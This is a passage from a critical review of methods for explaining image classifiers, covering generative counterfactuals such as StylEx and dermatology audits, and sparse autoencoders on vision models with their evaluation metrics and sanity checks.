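Varying the latent factor α turned 3s into 8s and changed the classifier's answer, but kept the slant and thickness of the writing. Varying β changed the slant and thickness but not the answer. A heatmap could not separate these properties, because slant and thickness affect the same pixels as the loops that distinguish an 8 from a 3.

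For a CNN that sorted pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, α had two dimensions and β had four. Replacing a dimension of α with a random value clearly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while doing the same to a dimension of β had almost no effect.

The rotation problem returns when α has two dimensions. Mixing them leaves I(α; Y) unchanged, so the objective separates what matters to the classifier from what does not, but it does not give each relevant property its own dimension. The two dimensions can also duplicate each other. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that requires two conditions at once, and found that with a small λ both dimensions pointed in the direction that changed the class probability most. With a larger λ they pointed in different directions, because together they had to represent the data. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did not test the method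 with people, but they called for research on how users understand such explanations.

### StylEx and its search for attributes

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which uses a version of StyleGAN2 to explain classifiers of larger and more realistic images. In StyleGAN2, a long list of numbers called style coordinates controls the image that the generator produces. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman had found that a single coordinate often controls one recognisable property of the image. But an ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained without the classifier, so its coordinates may not control the properties that the classifier uses.

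StylEx brings the classifier into the training. An encoder turns a photograph x into a code, to which StylEx attaches the classifier's output C(x). It computes the style coordinates from both, and the generator draws a copy x′. The training losses reward copies that look real and resemble the original, and one of them compares the classifier's outputs:

KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x))

If the probability of "dog" is 0.9 for the photograph and 0.6 for the copy, this loss is 0.31 nats. The loss therefore penalizes the generator for a copy that looks right but lacks a detail the classifier relies on.

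A search procedure, AttFind, then looks for coordinates that change the classifier's answer. To explain "dog", it takes images that the classifier does not call dogs, moves each coordinate up and down, and records how much the score for "dog" rises. It ignores any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions. Suppose that three cat photographs give these increases:

| Change | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 | Average |
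|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Larger pupils | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Dropped ears | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

AttFind first selects the open mouth, which has the highest average effect. It then sets aside the photographs on which this change had a large effect, say above 1, and repeats the search on the rest. Only photograph 3 remains, so AttFind selects the ears and stops. The resulting list covers all three photographs but omits the pupils, even though changing them had a large effect on two of the photographs. So a property's absence from the list is not evidence that the classifier ignores it.

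StylEx can explain a classifier's decision about one photograph by showing the coordinates that most affect the classifier's output when changed individually, or by adding changes one at a time until the decision flips.

### Recognising a change and describing it

The StylEx researchers at Google tested the top six coordinates for several classifiers with human participants. Participants saw two animations of the same coordinate changing in different images. They then saw two more animations, one of that coordinate and one of another, and picked the one that matched the first pair. Guessing would be right half the time. As a baseline, the researchers used coordinates of an ordinary StyleGAN2 that they selected with Wu and colleagues' method.

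A separate test without participants measured how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the classifier's answer on 1,000 random images. It also included a version of StylEx trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Match found: baseline | Match found: StylEx | Answer flipped: baseline | Answer flipped: StylEx trained without classifier | Answer flipped: StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
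| Perceived gender | 78% | 96% | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 85% | 98% | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91% | 92% | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats or dogs | 65% | 93% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | – | – | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Retinal disease | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

In the other user test, different participants watched four animations of one coordinate and described the most prominent change in one to four words. All of them used "glasses" for the top coordinate of the age classifier. The descriptions all had a word in common for every StylEx coordinate but one, compared with fewer than half of the baseline's coordinates. The test covered only faces, cats and dogs, because lay participants would have had more trouble finding words for leaves or retinas.

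This agreement is much better than Ross and colleagues found when students named the sliders of a VAE. But participants in both tests judged only whether a change was recognisable, and did not have to predict the classifier's answers. On leaves, they recognised the baseline's changes 91% of the time, but those changes rarely flipped the answer. StylEx's changes to cats and dogs were also easy to recognise, but ten of them flipped the answer for only a quarter of the images, and 40 were needed to reach 94%. The flip rates are the better evidence of faithfulness, because people can easily recognise a change that has little effect on the classifier.

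### Five skin-cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

Having medical experts audit a classifier is the closest anyone in this literature comes to a real task. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers on images of melanomas and of harmless lesions that resemble them. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection were smartphone apps, DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC was a reduced version of the winner of a 2020 competition.

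DeGrave and colleagues trained two generators for each classifier, one on 20,260 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument, and one on 889 ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator receives an image and a target range for the classifier's output, such as 0.9 to 1. It must produce a realistic image that reaches the target and be able to turn that image back into the original. The researchers used the generators to make a "benign" and a "malignant" version of the same lesion.

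DeGrave and colleagues adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. The original method assessed realism separately for each target, so a "malignant" version of an image had to resemble the real images that the classifier labeled malignant. If rulers were more common in those images, the generator could learn to draw rulers even if they didn't affect the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues changed the training so that the altered images only had to resemble skin images in general.

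They discarded pairs whose images fell on the same side of the classifier's threshold or contained visible artefacts. Two blinded dermatologists then independently compared thousands of pairs in random order. They said which version looked more like a melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

For every classifier, the dermatologists most often named a difference in the darkness of the lesion, which appeared in most pairs. Darker lesions usually went with "malignant", as they do for dermatologists. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type absent from its training data. The dermatologists also named medically relevant signs such as atypical pigment networks and the number of colours in the lesion. But they also found differences in the surrounding skin, including hair, brown spots, skin grooves and a pink tint, and the direction of these effects often varied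 between classifiers.

All the classifiers except ModelDerm generally agreed with the dermatologists about which version looked more malignant. Scanoma agreed with them most, but some of the others were more accurate, so agreement with experts is a poor guide to a classifier's quality.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of pink tint without the generator. They used a simple program to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's average estimate of malignancy by up to 0.17 and raised Scanoma's, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. This is strong evidence that pink tint affects both classifiers. They also treat it as validation of the other attributes, but concede that no reliable technique exists for changing most of them in isolation.

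### Eyeliner, X-rays and a panel of authors

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) applied StylEx to eight tasks, using chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outer eye. A panel that included machine-learning engineers, social scientists, an ophthalmologist and a radiologist examined the changes that most affected each classifier. Six of the paper's authors were on the panel, including two who had helped to develop the models, so it was much less independent than blinded dermatologists.

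Some changes matched known medical signs. The cataract classifier responded to spokes in the lens, and the classifier for abnormal X-rays responded to an enlarged left side of the heart. Other changes suggested flaws in the data. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, probably because anaemia is common among women of reproductive age. The panel also proposed possible discoveries, such as a link between pale eyelid margins and poorly controlled blood sugar.

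Lang and colleagues present these interpretations as hypotheses for later research. They compared them with the medical literature but did not test them independently. A match with the literature shows that a sign is plausible, not that the classifier uses it. A mismatch did not count against the panel's account either. For instance, the position of the collarbones affected the prediction of race in the opposite direction from what the panel expected, and the panel suggested that an imbalance in the data might be responsible. This may be true, but confirming it would require further analysis.

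Two of the classifiers were also fairly weak. Lang and colleagues had meant to explain classifiers with an area under the curve of about 0.8 or more (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the smoking and blood sugar classifiers scored 0.71 and 0.70.

The experts also could not describe some changes that they saw clearly in the animations. The paper contradicts itself about one change it names. Its summary links a prediction of "abnormal" to underexposed X-rays, but its results link the prediction to overexposed, darker ones.

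### When the generator misleads

A generator may be unable to draw what the classifier uses. In the StylEx tests, when the generator was trained without the retinal classifier, every retina it generated was classified as "healthy", and no change flipped the answer. Once the classifier was included in training, ten changes were enough to flip the answer for every image. DeGrave and colleagues similarly replaced part of their generator to preserve fine details such as hair, which then turned out to affect some classifiers. These results only partly answer the objection, because a flip shows that the generator can draw something sufficient to change the answer, but the classifier may also use other things that the generator cannot draw. Lang and colleagues add that StylEx can work poorly on images as varied as clinical photographs of skin.

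Even a capable generator may change several properties at once. StylEx reduces this risk by changing one coordinate at a time, and the user tests suggest that most of its changes look like a change to a single property. DeGrave and colleagues allow several changes in one image and argue that their training leaves only those that affect the classifier. However, they reduced the weight of the penalty for departing from the original from 100 to 3 so that people could see the differences, which also reduced the penalty for unnecessary changes. Requiring realistic images can add more unnecessary changes. If dark lesions usually occur on skin with brown spots, a realistic picture of a darker lesion may include added spots that the classifier ignores.

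DeGrave and colleagues found that the "malignant" versions of clinical photographs often had darker surrounding skin, especially for SIIM-ISIC, a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The darkening could reflect skin tone or lighting, and they acknowledge that their generators may mix the two. Either would be worrying, but each would need a different remedy.

Realistic pictures can also hide the real cause of a flip. StylEx's training rewards any copy that produces the right output from the classifier. In principle, the generator could achieve this with a faint pattern, like the speckle in an adversarial example, while also drawing a pair of glasses that people notice instead. People would then agree on the word "glasses" and be wrong about what changed the classifier's decision. The losses for realism and resemblance discourage such patterns but cannot exclude them.

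The best reply is to make the visible change by other means, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the pink tint. Researchers could photograph the same people with and without glasses, for example. They could also train a classifier to follow a known rule, as was done with the watermark and snout networks. The rule might be to rely on a ruler beside the lesion, and the test would be whether blinded dermatologists identify it.

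### Diffusion models and newer user studies

Researchers now also make counterfactual images with diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by gradually removing the noise. They can add noise to a photograph, then remove it while using the classifier's gradient to steer the image towards another class. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) uses diffusion to make counterfactuals for networks that output a quantity instead of a class.

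*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) introduced DiffEx, which explains classifiers with a text-to-image diffusion model. Its main quantitative evaluation consists of two user studies, one on the quality and disentanglement of edits, such as a change in the colour of a bird's beak, and one comparing DiffEx with Grad-CAM and StylEx. User studies were chosen because explanations are meant for people and no benchmark is universally accepted. Participants can judge whether only the beak has changed, but testing whether the beak affects the classifier's decision requires running the classifier on the edited images. A diffusion model trained without the classifier might also miss subtle details, as the ordinary StyleGAN2 did with retinas.

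A static counterfactual shows a change that the method has chosen. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of bird classification, users could select a different attribute and see the edited image and the updated prediction. With a real classifier, this would let people test their own guesses. The study used mock-up explanations to control what participants saw, so it can show how people react to the format but not whether the explanations accurately describe a network.

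Other recent studies examine what people want from counterfactuals using altered records instead of images. Automated methods usually look for the smallest change that flips the decision. In a pilot study with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people's preferred counterfactuals matched those with the smallest change in only 63.81% of cases. After a two-day study of credit applications with 41 participants, the researchers built a model of people's preferences that predicted their choices with 84.37% accuracy. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) had people rate 85 counterfactuals, shown as tables with the changed entries highlighted, on five qualities, including satisfaction.

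Judging explanations by people's preferences is reasonable for loan applicants, who may have to make the suggested change themselves. It could be harmful when auditing a skin-cancer classifier, because people might prefer an explanation that shows a darker lesion to one that shows a pink tint, even when the tint was what changed the classifier's answer.

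## Sparse features extracted from vision models

A unit in a vision model can respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so no single word describes it. To avoid this problem, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) replace a layer's units with a larger set of learned features, each of which should have one meaning.

### Superposition

A layer with 768 units could represent 768 features by giving each its own unit. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, layers represent many more features than they have units by giving each feature a direction, which is a fixed mixture of units. Most photographs contain only a few of the things a network can recognise, so directions that overlap slightly rarely interfere. Each unit then contributes to many directions, so it looks polysemantic.

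Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and three features. A cat's face produces the activations (1, 0), grass (0, 1) and the front of a car (0.6, 0.8). Unit A responds to both cats and cars, even though they are separate features. A cat of strength 3 on grass of strength 1 produces (3, 1). A cat of strength 2.25 with a car of strength 1.25 also produces (3, 1), so the activations alone don't determine whether the picture contains grass or a car.

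### From activations to sparse features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, like the autoencoders described earlier, but its input is a network's activations instead of an image. For an activation vector x, it computes

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)  x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here z contains the strengths of the features, x̂ is the reconstruction, b and c are learned constants, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns form the *dictionary*. Training makes x̂ resemble x and leaves the network under study unchanged.

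Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compare three ways to keep z sparse. The oldest uses ReLU and adds an L1 penalty to the loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zₖ|

The penalty grows with the total strength of the features. For (3, 1), the true explanation has a total of 3 + 1 = 4 and the one with the car has 2.25 + 1.25 = 3.5, so the penalty is lower for the explanation with the car, even though no car is present. The penalty also makes features too weak. If a single feature of strength 2 could explain x perfectly, the loss would be (2 − z)² + λz, and with λ = 0.2 the best z would be 1.9.

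*TopK* has no penalty and keeps only the K largest values. If the encoder used the dictionary's own directions, (3, 1) would give 3 for the cat, 1 for grass and 2.6 for the car. With K = 2, the SAE would then keep the cat and the car and drop the grass. A trained encoder can learn weights that avoid some of these mistakes, but it still chooses all the features in one step.

*Matching pursuit* chooses features one at a time. It first selects the cat, which has the highest score, 3, and subtracts it, leaving (0, 1). The cat now scores 0, grass 1 and the car 0.8, so it correctly selects grass next. But with equal amounts of cat and grass, the activations are (1, 1). The car then scores 1.4 and the others score 1, so matching pursuit wrongly selects the car first.

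In a layer with hundreds of units, directions can overlap much less than these three, so such mistakes should be rarer. But a researcher who trains an SAE on a real network has no list of true features to compare with the dictionary.

### The missing curves of InceptionV1

Olah and colleagues found units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles, but these units left some angles uncovered. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on five early layers of the network, using between two and eight times as many features as units. Gorton then measured how the features responded to artificial curves of known angle and radius. Some features matched the known curve units, and others responded to angles between those the units covered.

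Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE represented it mainly with three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the L1 penalty, the double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger, which suggests the double feature was a flaw of the SAE. This result also means that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses.

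Gorton presents these results as examples and does not try to show systematically that they are typical. The SAEs for the last two layers each covered only one branch (a group of filters of the same size). Later experiments showed that many features extend over several branches, so these SAEs must have missed some features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) also reports superposition across layers.

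Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt, trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft. The SAE turned the 768 channels of the last stage into 8,192 features and reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations. Sharma picked eight features whose strongest patches looked interpretable, including one for the struts between a biplane's wings. Another responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, but only on the Boeing 737. The label "landing gear" fits most of its top patches, but the feature may instead be a detector for the 737.

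Sharma tested the features by blurring the patches that activated them and comparing the effect on the classifier with that of blurring random patches. Sharma also set the features to zero and compared the effect with that of setting random features to zero. This second comparison is weak unless the random features were also active, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Sharma concludes that the features are partly interpretable and that some remain polysemantic.

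### The monosemanticity score

Most current work applies SAEs to transformers such as CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into one vector per patch and often another for the whole image. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed scoring a feature by how similar the images that activate it are. They rescale its activations over a set of images to run from 0 to 1, and average the similarity of all pairs of images with the weight

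aₙ · aₘ

where aₙ and aₘ are the feature's rescaled activations on images n and m. A separate network judges how similar the images are. Suppose that a feature has an activation of 1 on ten photographs of parrots and 0 on 990 others. If the parrot pictures have an average similarity of 0.8, the feature's *monosemanticity score* is 0.8.

In the layers of CLIP that Pach and colleagues tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best feature of an SAE with no more features than the layer had neurons scored at least 0.57, and with 64 times as many features the best score was 1.00. The comparison favours SAEs because a transformer's neurons usually take positive and negative values, so after rescaling, an ordinary image lies near the middle of the range. A neuron with an activation of 1 on the ten parrots and 0.5 on everything else would score about 0.0003 if the other images had nothing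 in common, because the unrelated pairs outweigh the pairs of parrots. The score therefore depends on how weakly a unit responds to other images as well as on whether the images that activate it most belong together. Reporting the best feature also favours large dictionaries, and a feature that responded to only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.

Pach and colleagues checked the score with 71 people on Mechanical Turk, collecting three answers to each of 1,000 questions. For each question, participants saw the top images of two neurons and chose which set was more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two neurons' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score thus matches people's impressions of which pictures belong together. But participants saw only top images,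 so they could not notice when a feature also responded weakly to something else. Oikarinen and colleagues raised the same problem about crowdsourced labels.

### Captions, a guess and a correlation

Chiaburu and colleagues wanted a score that tests whether a feature's meaning can be put into words. They adapted a method that researchers had developed for language models, in which one model explains a feature and a model then uses the explanation to predict its activations. Their version has five steps:

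1. Train an SAE on the vectors of image patches.
2. Find the ten images that activate a feature most, divide each into a 4 × 4 grid, and have LLaVA, a model that describes images, write a caption for every square.
3. Give a language model, Gemma, the captions for five of these images along with the feature's activations, scaled from 0 to 10. Gemma states in one sentence what the feature responds to.
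4. Give Gemma this sentence and the captions for the other five images and five random ones. Gemma predicts the activation for each of the 160 squares.
5. Compute the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

For one feature, Gemma's sentence described green vegetation, especially the textures, veins and shapes of leaves, grass and plants. The predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the activations. They were often too high, for example 9 where the true value was 5, but errors of scale don't affect a correlation. For one SAE, the average score over 100 features was 0.35. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average fell to −0.01, so the score depends on what the captions describe.

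This is a forward simulation with a language model as the participant. It can fail even when a feature has a clear meaning, because a caption may leave out the relevant detail. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of a low score comes from the feature and how much from the captions or Gemma.

### Sixteen people and two features

To compare the score with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people to do the same task with the images themselves. They removed five whose explanations were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". The other 16 studied two features from an SAE trained on bird photographs, one for branches and one for water. They looked at five images with the activations marked, explained each feature, and then predicted the activations in ten more images on a scale from 0 to 2.

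Gemma scored 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Chiaburu and colleagues also computed a score for each image. They excluded six of the 20 images because the feature was not active anywhere in them, which makes a correlation impossible to compute. Across the remaining 14, Gemma's scores and people's scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

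Chiaburu and colleagues call this estimate imprecise but still conclude that their score captures explanation quality as people perceive it. The experiment provides little evidence for this, because the correlation is between images and so indicates that Gemma and people tended to find the same images hard to predict. The score is meant to distinguish interpretable features from uninterpretable ones, and two features are too few to estimate how well it does this. Both features were also easy to name, and removing people who gave vague explanations made them look even easier. A better test would use perhaps 50 features, ranging from clear to meaningless, and compare Gemma's score with people's accuracy for each one.

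### Metrics that mostly disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three sparsity rules, three image encoders and three datasets. They computed seven measures for each SAE. Besides the monosemanticity score and the caption-based score, these included the quality of reconstruction, the share of features active at once, and *coherence*, the highest similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. Averaged over encoders and datasets, some of the results were:

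| Sparsity rule | Features active on a patch | Variance reconstructed | Monosemanticity score | Caption-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 50% | 96% | .040 | .26 |
| TopK | 20% | 94% | .022 | .08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | .006 | .35 |

Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation beyond ±0.6, and only one of those had the expected sign. Sparser SAEs tended to have dictionaries with near-duplicate directions, although in theory an SAE's features should be both sparse and nearly at right angles to each other. Neither the monosemanticity score nor the caption-based score correlated strongly with any other measure. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable.

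The conclusion is sensible, but two problems with the experiment weaken the evidence for it. First, most of the SAEs were hardly sparse. With the L1 penalty, about 6,000 of the 12,288 features were active on a typical patch, although the image encoder represents each patch with only 384 or 768 numbers. Pach and colleagues allowed about 20 active features. The results may therefore be weak evidence about SAEs as other researchers use them. The exception is the SAEs trained with matching pursuit, which had 100 active features and the highest average caption-based score.

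The other problem is that the monosemanticity formula printed by Pach and colleagues divides the weighted sum of similarities by the number of pairs, N(N − 1), instead of by the total weight. For the parrot feature this gives 0.00007 instead of 0.8, because nearly all of the million pairs have a weight of zero. The printed formula also could not give the 1.00 that Pach and colleagues report, since rescaling sets at least one image's activation to zero. They presumably divided by the total weight in practice, but Chiaburu and colleagues used the formula as printed, so their scores tend to fall as features become sparser. In all nine combinations of encoder and dataset, the score was highest with L1, lower with TopK and lowest with matching pursuit, the same order as the share of active features. The divisor may also be why Chiaburu and colleagues found higher monosemanticity scores for the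 original units of DINOv2 than for SAE features, while the caption-based score favoured the SAE. Repeating the analysis with the total weight as the divisor would show whether the two scores really disagree.

### Matching features to annotated concepts

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use two collections of photographs that people have already labelled. One shows birds, with labels for 312 attributes such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and the other shows everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each concept, they look for a feature that is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. Because an SAE may divide "striped belly" between a feature for stripes and one for bellies, they also allow combinations of up to three features, any of which may be active.

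A feature could pass this test by responding to something that accompanies the concept, so Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of images that differ in one respect. An image generator changed a bird's breast from plain to spotted, for example, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. They checked the results with a classifier and by hand. The score for the birds is

Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average change in whether the features matched to the new attribute are active, and Δ_rem the same for the old attribute. Suppose that in 100 pairs the "spotted" features switch on in 50 and off in 5, so Δ_add is 0.45. If the "plain" features switch off in 30 pairs and on in none, Δ_rem is −0.30, and the score is 0.75.

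Klotz and colleagues then tested the measures by comparing trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The score for edited images fell almost to zero without training, and the matching score also dropped clearly. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, hardly changed, so this average is no evidence that training produced meaningful features. Klotz and colleagues note that the score was not designed for judging a whole SAE.

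Klotz and colleagues also found that a bigger dictionary is not always better. For TopK on the bird photographs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while the score for edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches a concept by coincidence. They subtract an untrained SAE's matching score to correct for this, but the matching and edited-image scores still diverged. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size, whereas Pach and colleagues got their best monosemanticity scores from the largest dictionaries.

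This is stronger evidence about a feature's meaning than the similarity of its top images, because the edited pairs can show that a match was wrong. But it covers only annotated concepts, so an SAE could score badly because its features correspond to real properties of birds that the 312 attributes leave out.

### Nearly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on language models. They trained SAEs in which part of the network stayed random. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random and only its thresholds and the dictionary were trained. In the third, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

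These restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones: 0.87 versus 0.90 on an automated test of interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 on identifying concepts from single features, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on using features to edit the model's knowledge. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The restricted SAEs were less random than the comparison may suggest. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction learned from the data (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), while two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When only the dictionary was fixed, the encoder could still learn when each feature should be active, which is what interpretability tests measure. The results with a random encoder are harder for defenders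 of SAEs to explain.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations with known features. Each activation was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all reproduced 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others recovered almost none. Good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and the choice of sparsity rule can greatly affect how many it finds.

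### Where a feature is active and what activates it

Researchers usually interpret an SAE feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. This works fairly well in a CNN's early layers, because the activation at each position depends only on a small area around it. A transformer mixes information from the whole image, so a feature can be active at one patch because of something elsewhere.

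Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair". In one photograph it was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but when they traced the activation back to the image with a version of LRP for transformers, it came mainly from spilled pills. They report that the feature is active only when an image shows both spilled pills and a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch might have thought the feature detected floors.

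Han and colleagues ran an insertion test in which they added patches to a blank image and measured how quickly a feature's activation recovered. It recovered faster when they added patches in the order given by their method than when they added the most active patches first. However, a few patches on a blank background are unlike an ordinary photograph. They also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features that were active in a different part of the image from what caused them to activate were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. That figure depends on the researchers' own judgement, which they admit is subjective.

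The problem also affects the caption-based score, which pairs each square's caption with the activation in that square. For a feature like "Despair", Gemma would read that the feature is active on a floor and not on pills. Chiaburu and colleagues mostly used the last layer of their image encoders, where one would expect many such features, so some scores may be low because the active squares did not contain what caused the activation.

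### Another training run, other features

If an SAE finds features that belong to the network, a second SAE with a different random start should find the same ones. Earlier work by Paulo and Belrose showed that many features have no close counterpart in the second SAE. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features also do the same thing. Li paired the features of two SAEs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible, removed a feature from a layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP, and recorded the change δ in the encoder's output. Removing its partner from the other SAE instead gave a change δ′. The error is

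Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over 500 images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a partner whose removal has the same effect at half the strength just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

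No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when Li shuffled the partners among trained features, so the agreement is real, though far from complete. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that Li classed as strong matches failed despite their similar directions, because two features can point the same way but be active on different patches.

Smaller dictionaries seem to be more stable. In Li's preliminary experiment on layer 11 of DINOv2, the pass rate was 70% for SAEs with 3,072 features and 41% for those with 6,144. This fits Klotz and colleagues' preference for moderate sizes. However, Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and more data might make large dictionaries more stable too.

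Li notes that other researchers found groups of features reproduce across training runs when single features do not. This resembles the rotation problem of VAEs. But in Li's experiment, even a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features rarely reproduced the effect of a feature that had no good match there.

A feature that recurs across SAEs could still have the wrong label. Li tried to test whether matching features would get the same label, but the available annotations provided labels for too few of them. In practice, it makes sense to train several SAEs and be cautious about labeling a feature that appears in only one.

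### What the features are good for

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) makes a more favourable case. The researchers compared DINOv2's SAE features with WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and counted features that were active on all the ImageNet classes under one heading and no others. They found 479 among 491,520 SAE features, but only 6 among the same number of random directions. In one late layer, 90 such features covered several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. This is good evidence that training finds more of these features than random directions do, although they make up only 0.1% of the SAE features, and a feature active on only one class counts automatically.

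They also trained simple classifiers on the encoders' original outputs and on SAE features, using ordinary ImageNet photographs, and tested them on other kinds of image. The accuracies, without and with the SAE, were:

| Encoder | ImageNet | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2% → 83.8% | 75.0% → 75.5% | 62.2% → 63.4% | 58.2% → 61.8% | 75.2% → 66.3% |
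| CLIP | 79.7% → 81.9% | 70.2% → 72.5% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 42.1% → 39.6% | 57.5% → 55.8% |
| ResNet | 80.1% → 78.3% | 68.6% → 66.4% | 28.8% → 25.4% | 5.0% → 2.6% | 27.3% → 23.2% |

Olson and colleagues call the gains striking, but DINOv2 lost nearly nine points on artworks, and ResNet, the only convolutional network of the three, did worse on every test. They suspect that ResNet's features are too specific to ImageNet. The gains are also weak evidence that the features are interpretable, because a classifier can benefit from features that nobody understands.

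Steering is more relevant, because it tests whether changing a feature changes the output in the way the feature's name implies. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between CLIP's image encoder and the language model in LLaVA. They set one feature to a chosen value in every patch, decoded the result and passed it to the language model, which answered as usual. They report that this can make LLaVA describe something that is not in the picture or leave out something that is. Olson and colleagues report similar control over the images that a diffusion model generates.

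If people can predict from a feature's label what steering will change, that is evidence for the label that a set of similar photographs cannot provide. But a very high value may produce effects that the feature never has on ordinary images, as with the filters that Chouman and colleagues multiplied by 50. Steering results also need to be compared with those from partly random SAEs, which were as effective as fully trained SAEs at editing language models in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments.
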